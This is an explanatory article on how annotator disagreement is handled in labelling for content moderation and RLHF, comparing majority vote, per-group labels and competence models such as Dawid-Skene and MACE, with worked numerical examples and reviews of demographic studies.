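# Estimating annotator competence and labels separately for demographic groups

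## What does a single label leave out?

Annotators label items, such as online comments or chatbot replies, so that people can train a machine learning model or check what it has learned. Because any annotator can make mistakes, projects usually ask several to label the same item and then combine their answers into a single consensus label. This works well when the answer is clear. But annotators often disagree on questions such as whether a remark is offensive, partly because some are careless and partly because people of different ages, races or political views judge the remark differently. A small family of statistical methods tries to account for both causes by estimating a separate label for each group of annotators and judging each annotator's reliability against their own group.

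Suppose five annotators label a comment left under a news story, "Looks like somebody's grandma found the internet." Three annotators in their twenties choose "not offensive", and two in their seventies choose "offensive". Under majority vote, the comment goes into the dataset as "not offensive".

The single label leaves out the two dissenting labels and how close the vote was. A comment that all five people found harmless would carry the same label. Anyone who uses the dataset later can't see that the annotators split by age. The result also depended on who was recruited. If the project had recruited three people in their seventies and two in their twenties, with the same opinions in each age group, the comment would have been labeled "offensive".

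Whether this matters depends on why the two annotators dissented, and there are at least four possible reasons. They may have clicked through a long queue without reading. The comment may be ambiguous, because the same words could come from a grandson affectionately teasing his grandmother about her first post or from a stranger dismissing her argument, and the annotators can't see which it is. The two may mark down all sarcasm, in which case their age is a coincidence. Or people in their seventies may tend to hear a sneer that people in their twenties miss, in which case two other annotators of the same age would probably have given the same answer.

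*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates much the same causes and adds a useful test, which is whether the annotator would stand by the label on a later look. In one of its illustrations, two people with different thresholds for offence disagree about "You're being ridiculous", and each gives the same answer every time. With "Oh, that's just perfect", neither person can give a stable answer, because the item lacks the context needed to interpret the words. With "Whatever you say, boss", both annotators think sarcasm is offensive, but one of them habitually fails to notice it. That person's labels are consistent but wrong by their own standard, so consistent disagreement does not by itself prove a difference of opinion.

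An annotator may also have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use the survey-research term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone gives only because the form requires one.

Five labels on one comment aren't enough to tell which of these is true. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, face the same limit with HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that three annotators each sorted into hate speech, offensive or normal. They concede that a two-to-one split could come from one person misreading the post. Since HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators, they also can't tell a cultural difference from a personal quirk. Distinguishing these explanations would require seeing how the same annotators label other items and how other members of their groups label the same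 item.

### Where the labels go

A project begins with written instructions and a list of permitted labels. Its designers recruit annotators, often crowdworkers and sometimes specialists such as psychiatrists, and give each a share of the items. Someone then combines the answers, by majority vote or another method. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes projects that have annotators discuss each disagreement or bring in a tie-breaker, and others that set the disputed items aside as too hard.

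Majority vote is still common practice. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful election posts, treats the majority label from three annotators as correct. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does the same with three evaluators to check its automated judges of chatbot safety, and drops the cases without a majority. Every remaining case then has a majority label, but the cases on which people differ most are gone.

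Content moderation is the most familiar use. Platforms can't have people read everything, so they train classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on labelled examples. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, cites Meta's report that AI tools find about 95% of the hate speech it removes from Facebook and Instagram before any user complains. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores the toxicity of short texts from 0 to 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* was among the publishers that used it in their comment systems. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so outsiders can't check whose sense of toxicity the scores reflect. Researchers also used the scores to filter training text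 for language models and to grade the models' output, so the annotators' judgements affected more than comment moderation. The service's last day is December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Safety testing of chatbots relies on the same kind of data. Llama Guard, a classifier that separates safe from unsafe content, was trained on human labels, and many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) treat human ratings as the right answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) observe that when raters disagree, the usual response is to average their ratings and assume that more data will cancel out the disagreement.

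Labels also shape how a chatbot behaves in the first place, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lays out its simplest form in four steps:

1. Annotators rank possible outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several annotators ranked the same output, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority rule.
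3. The developers use the result to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output.
4. They adjust the language model so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly.

If step 2 produces only the winning label, the later steps proceed as if the annotators had agreed. Coyne notes that developers could pass on a percentage instead. The grandma comment would then count as 40% offensive, which shows that the vote was close but not that the annotators were divided by age.

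Outsiders often can't recover individual annotators' judgements once they have been merged. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) report in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public datasets of human preferences contain either one annotator's judgement or a single consensus label per example. One exception they mention is HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, whose makers first published only the average of five annotators' scores and later released the individual scores.

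### Noise and signal

Researchers call annotator disagreement noise when it hides the answer they want, and signal when it carries information worth keeping. Kraus and Kroll attribute noise to human error or bad method, such as lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes by whoever runs the project. Signal arises when the task requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience. How much of each to expect depends on the task. When annotators count how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document, disagreement means someone has made a mistake, but when they identify sexist language, reasonable people will disagree even if all of them are paying attention. Labelling pictures falls somewhere in between, since a picture can be genuinely unclear. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish annotation error from "human label variation", the common name in this literature for legitimate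 disagreement.

Subjective tasks do not get rid of noise, though. The same five labels can contain a sincere objection and a stray click.

Spam is noise that comes from labelling without regard to the item, whether out of carelessness, haste or sabotage. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any departure from the label that its statistical model treats as correct. This includes honest misreadings and sincere opinions that are unusual within the annotator's group.

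Systematic disagreement, by contrast, recurs between groups and does not come from spam or chance. It matters most here, but it need not reflect a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. If the older annotators took "offensive" to mean rude and the younger ones took it to mean hateful, the two groups would disagree reliably because they were answering different questions. Clearer instructions might then help more than a second label.

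Whether a label counts as noise also depends on what one wants to know. If the two dissenters on the grandma comment are just unusually strict people, their labels are useful to someone building a filter for each user but misleading to someone who wants to know what people in their seventies think.

### Three responses to disagreement

One response is to infer a single truth. Majority vote does this crudely, while competence models also estimate how reliable each annotator is and give the reliable ones more weight. Both methods assume that each item has one correct label for everyone, so they treat any departure from it as an error. That assumption is fair for counting names. It is a problem for the grandma comment, because if the two older annotators are repeatedly outvoted on jokes about age, they start to look incompetent, however carefully they read.

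Another response is to keep every label. Developers can train a model on the full range of answers or have it predict each annotator's answer, so nobody has to choose a single correct one. The strongest version of this view is that on subjective questions no annotator's answer is more valid than another's. Kraus and Kroll object that some noise is always present, and that keeping every label keeps the noise too. They seem clearly right, since someone who clicked at random has not expressed a perspective. Still, keeping the raw labels spares developers from having to decide in advance which groups matter.

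The remaining option is to infer one label per group. The grandma comment would get "not offensive" for annotators in their twenties and "offensive" for those in their seventies. NUTMEG, a model built by Ivey and colleagues, does this while also estimating each annotator's competence. An annotator who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group therefore need not be treated as careless.

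This approach still assumes that each item has one correct label within a group, which every member gives when they are trying. Ivey and colleagues call this a simplification and expect real groups to vary more. A woman of seventy-five who finds the grandma joke funny would count as mistaken about her own generation's view. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that a pattern across a group does not reliably predict what any one member will answer. The method also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and the groups have to be ones that divide opinion on the task. If opinion on the grandma comment divided mainly between people who use social media daily and people who don't, sorting the annotators by age would capture that divide only partly.

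Ivey and colleagues propose combining these responses by first inferring group labels, to remove some of the noise, and then giving those labels to the methods that learn from disagreement.

### The group that labels and the group the item is about

"Per group" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. It can refer to the annotators' own group, such as people in their seventies, or to the target group, the people an item is about or directed at. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) uses "target group" for the demographic groups that a text may harm.

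The target of the grandma comment is older women. If one of the two annotators in their seventies is a man, he shares the target group's age but not its sex. If the same five people labelled a joke about teenagers, the target group would change but the annotator groups would stay the same. The claim that a classifier "performs worse for older people" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the classifier predicts older annotators' judgements badly or that it makes more mistakes on comments about older people, and a classifier could have either fault without the other.

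The relation between the annotator's group and the group a statement targets can matter as much as either group alone. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a targeted group are typically well placed to judge whether a statement harms them, because they bear the consequences and tend to have the most relevant experience. When they are a small part of the annotator pool, a majority vote can hide their view. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, therefore record both groups for every label. They also point out that an annotator's connection to an item can matter even when nobody is under attack. "Quite good" is a warmer or cooler compliment depending on whether the speaker is British or American, and an annotator who doesn't know the idiom may misjudge it.

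NUTMEG sorts labels by the annotator's group, regardless of whom the item is about. Most of what follows also concerns groups of annotators, and "group" on its own refers to them.

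## Do demographic groups label differently?

Inferring a label for each group is useful only if the groups judge items differently. Some studies find that average ratings differ by age, race or sex, while others find that knowing an annotator's age, race and sex barely helps to predict their labels. These findings can both be true of the same data because the first is about groups and the second is about individuals, and a model like NUTMEG depends on both.

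### Gaps between group averages

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset that Ivey and colleagues later used to test NUTMEG. Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 paid participants through the website Prolific, in proportions that matched the US population by sex, age and race. Each person either rated how offensive Reddit comments are, rated how polite emails are, rewrote emails to sound more polite, or answered questions about a passage. For the offensiveness task, 262 people rated about 50 comments each from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The 1,500 comments received an average of 8.7 ratings each.

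They then used a regression to estimate how much each attribute shifted the offensiveness ratings, with the comment and the other attributes held constant. Men and women did not differ measurably. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher and White annotators rated them 0.10 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25, the same direction as the imagined split over the grandma comment. Education made no clear difference to offensiveness ratings, but people with a college degree rated the same email 0.15 points less polite than people with only a high school education.

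These shifts are small on a five-point scale, and they may be even smaller in everyday data. Pei and Jurgens chose many borderline comments because they expected annotators' backgrounds to matter most there.

A gap between groups can also reflect a difference in accuracy rather than opinion. On the question-answering task, which had correct answers, annotators aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than the youngest on a scale from 0 to 1, and people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than people with only a high school education. Estimating a separate correct answer for each age group would make no sense on this task.

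The Reddit comments already had offensiveness scores from an earlier project, Ruddit. White participants' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with those scores, compared with only about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens take this as a sign that the earlier annotators were mostly White, but the number of annotators could also explain the gap. A sample that mirrors the US population has far more White annotators per comment. Averaging more ratings reduces noise, so the White average would correlate better with the Ruddit scores even if all the groups held the same views.

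Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked annotators about their beliefs as well as their identity. In their first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Participants also answered questions measuring attitudes such as belief in free speech and endorsement of racist beliefs. The second study imitated an ordinary labelling project, with 173 people rating 571 posts and six ratings per post.

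Annotators' beliefs were much more strongly related to their ratings than their identity was. In the first study, the more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts, with a correlation of −0.51 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). The correlation between political conservatism and offensiveness ratings was −0.37. Women found these posts more offensive than men did, by 0.32 standard deviations, and Black annotators found them more offensive than White annotators did, by 0.30. Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and White annotators 3.59, so both groups found them quite offensive. The two groups' ratings of posts in African American English didn't differ reliably, although Sap and colleagues had expected White annotators to rate those posts as more offensive.

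*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The larger version, DICES-990, has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. For DICES-350, 123 American raters all judged the same 350 conversations. This design is much better for comparing groups, since no group can look stricter merely because it received worse conversations. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

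Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some attributes affect safety judgements more than others. When they compared agreement among raters of the same race, Latine raters agreed most by a standard reliability statistic, but White raters agreed most by two simpler measures. The researchers say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error.

### Does splitting the annotators explain a divided vote?

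A more recent approach takes items on which annotators are visibly divided and checks whether the division disappears within each group. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) applied it to both versions of DICES, Sap and colleagues' data, and about 106,000 social media comments from Kumar and colleagues (2021), which have about five labels each.

Their measure of division is called nDFU, for "normalized distance from unimodality". It works on a bar chart of the labels for one item:

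1. Find the tallest bar.
2. Walk away from it in both directions. If opinion has a single centre, the bars only get shorter or stay level.
3. Find the largest rise from one bar to the next, and divide it by the height of the tallest bar.

Suppose ten people rate a comment from 1 to 5. Four men choose 1 and one chooses 2, while two women choose 4 and three choose 5. A histogram of the ratings has bars of height 4, 1, 0, 2 and 3. Moving away from the tallest bar, the largest rise is from 0 to 2, so nDFU is 2/4, or 0.5. Splitting the ratings by gender removes this division, because each group's bars only fall away from its tallest bar, which makes nDFU 0 for both men and women.

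Real splits are never this clean, and a small group can look united just because it has few labels. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore compare each real group with random ones. If 80 men and 20 women labelled an item, they repeatedly shuffle the annotators into groups of 80 and 20 and average the nDFU of those. They then average over all the divided items in a dataset and compute a score called apunim:

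apunim = (nDFU in the real group − nDFU in random groups) / (1 − nDFU in random groups)

They calculate nDFU separately for each item because groups can disagree in opposite directions on different items. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, pooling the ratings of the two comments makes both groups look internally split and hides the role of gender.

The abstract says that gender and race consistently explain the patterns of division. The detailed results are patchier:

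| Data | Labels per item | Gender: significant scores | Race: significant scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | about 6 | men 0.091, women −0.244 | none |
| Kumar and colleagues | about 5 | none | Black 0.207 |
| DICES-350 | 123 | none | Black −0.043, Asian 0.066 |
| DICES-990 | 60 to 70 | men 0.028, women −0.025 | Black 0.091, Latino −0.133, White −0.120, other 0.075 |

Gender has a significant score in two of the four datasets, and race in three. Most of the scores are small, and the score for Black annotators changes sign between the two versions of DICES. The label counts for DICES come from Aroyo and colleagues because the overview table in the 2026 paper swaps the two versions.

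It is also unclear what the sign of a score means. In the example above, the women have an nDFU of 0. If random groups of five averaged 0.3, the women's score would be (0 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about −0.43. So the formula gives a negative score to a group that agrees internally. But the paper's guide to reading the scores interprets a negative score as a group divided among itself, and a positive one as a group that disagrees with everyone else. If the formula is right, the 0.207 for Black annotators in the Kumar data means that they disagreed with one another more than a random set of annotators would, which would be a reason not to give them a single label.

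The significance test seems lenient too. As described, it checks whether the average score of 100 random splits differs from the real score. Drawing more random splits makes the estimate of that average more precise, so with enough splits even a trivial difference will count as significant. A stricter test would count how often a random split does as well as the real one. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried such a test but gave it up because it took too much computing time.

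Their other main result is about inherent polarization, their term for division that no grouping of the annotators can explain. They look for the group of three or more annotators with the lowest nDFU, regardless of what its members have in common. If even that group is divided, no trait can explain the division, including gender, race and any trait that wasn't recorded. They found many such comments in the Sap and Kumar data and none in DICES.

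The term "inherent" is misleading because the result depends heavily on the number of annotators. Suppose five people give the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. No three of them chose the same or adjacent ratings, so every group of three or more is divided. If a sixth person chooses 5, three people agree. In DICES the raters could answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure", so among any seven of them at least three must have given the same answer. Inherent polarization must then be zero, however much the raters disagree. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that the cause may be that too few people labelled each comment, and they estimate that 20 per item would be enough. Five labels are often too few to show which groups, if any, are behind a split.

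### Strict groups or strict people?

Annotators within the same group differ in how strict they are. The POPQUORN regression allowed for differences between comments but not between annotators, so its group gaps look more certain than they are. If a group has 20 members and one of them is unusually strict, that person's 50 ratings count as 50 separate pieces of evidence that the group is strict.

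Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings with a separate baseline for each annotator. After that, no demographic attribute had a clear effect on its own. They also found no such effect in the 17,693 labels by 1,385 people that they used from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. They think the annotator baselines may explain why their result differs from Pei and Jurgens's.

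This is probably the most serious evidence against the premise of group labels, since it casts doubt on whether the average gaps exist, though it doesn't prove that they are zero. Maurer and colleagues used a method that shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero. That is sensible when screening thousands of possible effects, but it could easily hide a real gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

The effects that survived depended on the item or on a second attribute. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would average out these opposite effects. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) also argues for studying combinations of attributes, in ratings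 of chatbots.

Some of these effects are accidental. Hindu annotators, for example, seemed to react differently to comments full of slang and misspellings. But Maurer and colleagues found that more Hindu annotators had happened to receive such comments, and had tended to rate those particular comments as not hateful.

They also checked whether such patterns hold for new annotators, using D3CODE, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity by annotators from several countries, with about 32 labels per item. They split its 4,309 annotators at random into two halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Roughly half of the effects appeared in both. A project that recruited a second set of annotators with the same demographic mix could therefore expect to see only some of the same group differences.

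### Predicting one person's labels

Another approach is to test whether a computer model predicts an annotator's labels better when given the annotator's demographic group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 111,780 labels by 5,002 annotators from the Kumar data. "Ecological fallacy" is the statistical term for assuming that each member of a group matches the group's average, the mistake that Xu and Jurgens warn about.

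The study started with a model that has a shared part, which reads the comment, and a small separate part for each annotator, which learns that person's habits. It then added a layer for each demographic group, so that all the women, for example, shared some of the model's parameters. As a control, it shuffled people between groups at random. If the real groups carry useful information, the model should predict labels better with them than with the shuffled groups.

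Adding group layers did not significantly improve the model's predictions for women. Its F1 score for them, which runs from 0 to 100 here and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. Age, education and sexual orientation gave no significant gains either. The test was limited because the model already had examples of each person's labels, which may have left little for their group to add, and because it used only one attribute at a time.

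*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) dealt with both. Pei and Jurgens, who made POPQUORN, were among the co-authors. The five datasets, with 147,297 labels by 2,614 people, included DICES-350 and the POPQUORN ratings of offensiveness and politeness. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each label from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the annotator's ID number.

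When the model had other labels by the same people, the four attributes helped a little and the ID number helped much more. Adding the attributes to the ID number brought no further improvement. When the model predicted the labels of new people, the attributes made almost no difference.

The researchers then found that the gains came mainly from annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the data. The attributes did not consistently help for people who shared a combination with many others. The model was apparently using the attributes to identify individual annotators. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would, and the model can learn her personal habits without learning anything about Hispanic women.

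Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reach the opposite conclusion, partly from the same Kumar data. They argue that the 2023 experiment failed because each annotator had too few labels to train a separate part of the model. Their model combines more attributes and learns to place annotators who give similar labels close together. On hate speech, it reached an F1 of 0.725 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.415 for a model that used only the text.

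That gap is mostly an artefact of the comparison. With two other standard ways of encoding the text, the text-only model did far better, and the demographic model's advantage shrank to about 0.01 on hate speech and 0.03 to 0.04 on toxicity. Part of even this small gain may come from the training labels rather than demographics, because the text-only model learned from majority labels and the demographic model from individual ones. Zhang and Çöltekin also kept the texts separate between training and testing, but not the annotators. With eight or so attributes per person, many combinations will be rare enough to identify individual annotators. Their result is therefore compatible with *Beyond Demographics*, and only a test on unseen annotators could show otherwise.

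### How a real gap can explain so little

Suppose that 60% of women and 45% of men would call a certain comment offensive, and that equal numbers of each label it. A study with enough annotators could confirm the 15-point gap, but gender would explain only about 2% of the variance in the labels.

If "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the overall average is 0.525 and the total variance is 0.525 × 0.475, or about 0.249. Each gender's average lies 0.075 from the overall one, so the variance between the genders is 0.075², or about 0.0056. Gender therefore explains 2.3% of the total variance, and the other 97.7% is disagreement among women and among men. Even a gap twice as wide, 67.5% against 37.5%, would explain 9%.

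Knowing someone's gender therefore helps only a little in predicting their answer. Guessing "offensive" for everyone is right 52.5% of the time, while guessing "offensive" for women and "not offensive" for men is right 57.5% of the time.

Sap and colleagues found that the difference between men and women explains roughly 2.5% of the variance in how offensive people rated anti-Black posts, while endorsement of racist beliefs explains about 26%. To predict how an individual will label an item, it is better to ask about relevant beliefs than about demographic group, and better still to look at how the person has labelled other items.

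Group labels are useful when the typical answer differs between groups, even if many members dissent. In the example, most women say "offensive" and most men say "not offensive", so the two groups get different labels. Group labels can therefore be useful even though demographics fail to predict how individuals label.

An average gap between groups doesn't establish that they need separate labels, either. If 75% of women and 60% of men called a comment offensive, the gap would be 15 points, but majority vote would give both groups the same label. The need for separate labels depends on the disagreement rate, d, which is the share of items on which the two groups' labels differ. A regression on average ratings can't measure d. Two groups might have a steady gap but the same majority answer on every item, or they might have no average gap because women are stricter about some comments and men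 about others. So the lack of a difference between men and women in POPQUORN doesn't rule out separate labels, and the difference between age groups doesn't mean they are needed.

Raters can also be grouped by expertise or by how they label, rather than by demographics. On DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues found that the raters' majority vote differed from the judgement of trust and safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of those cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". Other researchers, such as Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) in *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, infer the groups from the labels.

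The evidence about individuals does matter for how NUTMEG scores annotators. In the first example, the consensus label would be "offensive", by 52.5% to 47.5%, and 55% of the men would count as wrong. If each gender had its own label, the men's would be "not offensive" and the women's "offensive", but 45% of the men and 40% of the women would still count as wrong. On a comment like this, separate labels make the scoring only a little fairer to men.

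## How do single-truth models score annotators?

Single-truth models estimate which annotators are reliable and which labels are correct at the same time, using only the labels the annotators gave. They estimate the two together because working out either one requires knowing the other.

The first single-truth model came from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer makes mistakes when a patient's "true" response is unknown. Its example is a set of patient histories in which several doctors questioned the same patients. A patient either has had a certain symptom or hasn't, so it was natural to assume a single truth.

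### The Dawid-Skene model

The model treats the true labels as hidden and describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label when the true label is "offensive" and when it is "not offensive". One annotator might catch 70% of offensive comments and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, while another might catch 90% and wrongly flag 30%. Both could have the same overall accuracy, but an "offensive" label from the first is stronger evidence that a comment is offensive.

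The model also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, call this the key assumption. Annotators who share an opinion violate this assumption because they depart from the consensus on the same items.

Dawid and Skene fitted the model with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two estimates:

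1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as each label's share of the votes.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and work out how common each label is and what each annotator's confusion matrix looks like.
3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal say whether photographs show a bird, and Ben never sees the fifth photograph.

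| Photo | Ann | Ben | Cal | Probability of a bird at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | no | no | no | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 4 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 5 | yes | – | no | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.5, so the expected number of birds in the five photos is initially 2.5. Ann said "yes" to photos 1, 2 and 5, which account for 2.17 of those birds, so her estimated rate of recognising birds is 2.17/2.5, or 87%. The same three photos account for 0.83 of the 2.5 non-birds, so her estimated false alarm rate is 33%. Cal's two rates are 53% and 27%.

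Step 3 multiplies how common a label is by the probability that each annotator would have answered as they did. On photo 5, Ann said "yes" and Cal said "no":

- Bird: 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.47 = 0.20
- No bird: 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.73 = 0.12

The probability of a bird is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.12), or about 0.62. A second round raises it to 0.82. By then, Cal's estimated chance of saying "no" is 60% whether or not there is a bird, so his "no" provides almost no evidence. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) shows that such a vote cancels out because it multiplies the probability of every label by the same number. The model therefore discounts Cal's vote without anyone having to identify and remove him.

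But the only evidence that Ann is better than Cal is that she agrees with Ben. If Ann and Ben shared a misconception about what counts as a bird, the calculation would be the same. In cultural consensus theory, a related approach from anthropology, this kind of score measures how well someone knows a group's shared beliefs, which seems a more modest interpretation.

The model's most probable label can also differ from the majority's. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two annotators choose category 1 and a more reliable one chooses category 2, which is four times as common in the data. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11, in large part because category 2 is so common. If the categories were equally common, the probability would be 0.34, still below a half.

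Ibrahim and colleagues note that EM can settle on a solution that is only better than nearby ones, so the starting guess matters. The labels alone also don't determine which hidden category is which. A solution that swaps birds and non-birds, and treats every annotator as nearly always wrong, fits the labels equally well. Starting from the vote shares steers the model away from that solution by assuming that most people are right.

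### MACE

With a five-point scale, a confusion matrix has 20 free numbers for each annotator, which is a lot to learn from someone who labelled 50 items. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, proposed a simpler model that needs five. MACE stands for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. Its makers had in mind crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who click quickly through tasks to earn more. It describes each label as the result of four steps:

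1. The item has a true label, T. Before anyone votes, every label is equally likely.
2. A spam switch, S, is either on or off for this annotator on this item. It is off with probability θ (theta), the annotator's competence.
3. If the switch is off, the annotator gives the true label, without fail.
4. If the switch is on, the annotator picks a label without regard to the item, following a personal spam habit, ξ (xi). This is a list of probabilities, one for each label.

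Someone who always clicks the first option has a ξ of 1 for that option and 0 for the rest. Hovy and colleagues admit that step 3 is unrealistic, since people who try still make mistakes. They accept it to keep the model simple, because a model with too many parameters can fit coincidences in the data. As a result, the model treats every honest mistake as spam.

The Bayesian version of MACE adds prior beliefs about annotators. Its prior for θ, a Beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, favours values near 0 and 1, on the assumption that most annotators either try or don't care. The prior for ξ, a Dirichlet distribution with its parameters at 10, works roughly like ten imaginary spam labels of each kind. It pulls the estimate of ξ towards an even spread until the annotator's own labels outweigh it. Hovy and colleagues fit this version with variational Bayes, an approximate method that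 alternates much as EM does. On one dataset about word meanings, the correlation between θ and annotators' true accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.90 with the priors.

MACE weights each vote by how much more likely it is under one true label than under another. With two labels and spam split evenly between them, an annotator with competence θ gives the true label with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2 = (1 + θ)/2 and the wrong one with probability (1 − θ)/2. Each vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of its label by (1 + θ)/(1 − θ). This factor is 19 for a competence of 0.9, 4 for 0.6, and 1 for 0, which leaves the odds unchanged. Since 19 is more than 4 × 4, one annotator at 0.9 outvotes two at 0.6 who disagree.

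Competence is thus a stricter measure than accuracy. An annotator with a competence of 0.6 gives the model's label 80% of the time, because half of their spam matches that label by chance.

When an annotator favors one label while spamming, their votes for different labels carry different weight. If someone has a competence of 0.2 and always clicks "not offensive" when spamming, their "not offensive" vote multiplies the odds that the item is not offensive by only 1.25, but their "offensive" vote is decisive because they never click it without reading.

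### Where the approach works

On factual tasks, these models work as intended. Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three crowdsourced language tasks for which experts had supplied the answers. In one, 164 annotators labelled 800 items according to whether one sentence follows from another. MACE recovered 93% of the experts' answers, compared with 90% for majority vote. On a task about the timing of events, MACE recovered 94% and majority vote 93%. On word meanings, where nearly everyone was right, both reached 99%. MACE had a clearer advantage in scoring annotators. Its competence scores had a correlation of at least 0.90 with annotators' true accuracy on all three tasks, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for scores based on how often each annotator agreed with the others.

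Hovy and colleagues point out another flaw in filtering annotators by simple agreement. Removing the annotator who agrees least with the others always raises the average agreement, however good that person's work was, so a project could keep removing people until only one annotator was left. MACE instead keeps every annotator and adjusts how much weight each one's labels get.

The models improve more on majority vote when the annotators are worse. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) uses data from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players decide, for instance, whether a phrase introduces something new to a text or refers to something already mentioned. Majority vote matched the expert answers 88% of the time, MACE 93% and Dawid-Skene 94%.

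Some players of the game had confessed to spamming, but the typical one was still right 55% of the time because "new" is such a common answer. Paun and colleagues report that MACE estimated a competence of 0.00 for one of these spammers and a 99% chance of choosing "new", compared with a competence of 0.92 for an established player. In the Dawid-Skene matrix, the same spammer chose "new" at least 92% of the time, whatever the true answer was. Plain accuracy would have separated the two players much less sharply.

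*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid-Skene recovered labels 6 to 7 percentage points more accurately than majority vote. Without adversarial annotators in the pool, its advantage was 3 to 3.5 points. The test favored Dawid-Skene because the annotators were simulated with independent errors, as the model assumes.

Single-truth models are defensible when a question has a correct answer. Someone who keeps departing from the consensus is then usually making mistakes, and that person's votes should count for less. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticises the use of Dawid-Skene on subjective data but still calls it "the right tool when disagreement reflects annotator error".

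### What happens to a dissenting group

Now suppose that the annotators come from two groups whose true labels differ on a share d of the items. The formula below is a new derivation and does not come from the MACE paper. It rests on these assumptions:

- There are two possible labels, and annotators who spam choose each of them half the time. The model's ξ is even too.
- The consensus label is always the larger group's true label. "Larger" here means the group that supplies more of the labels.
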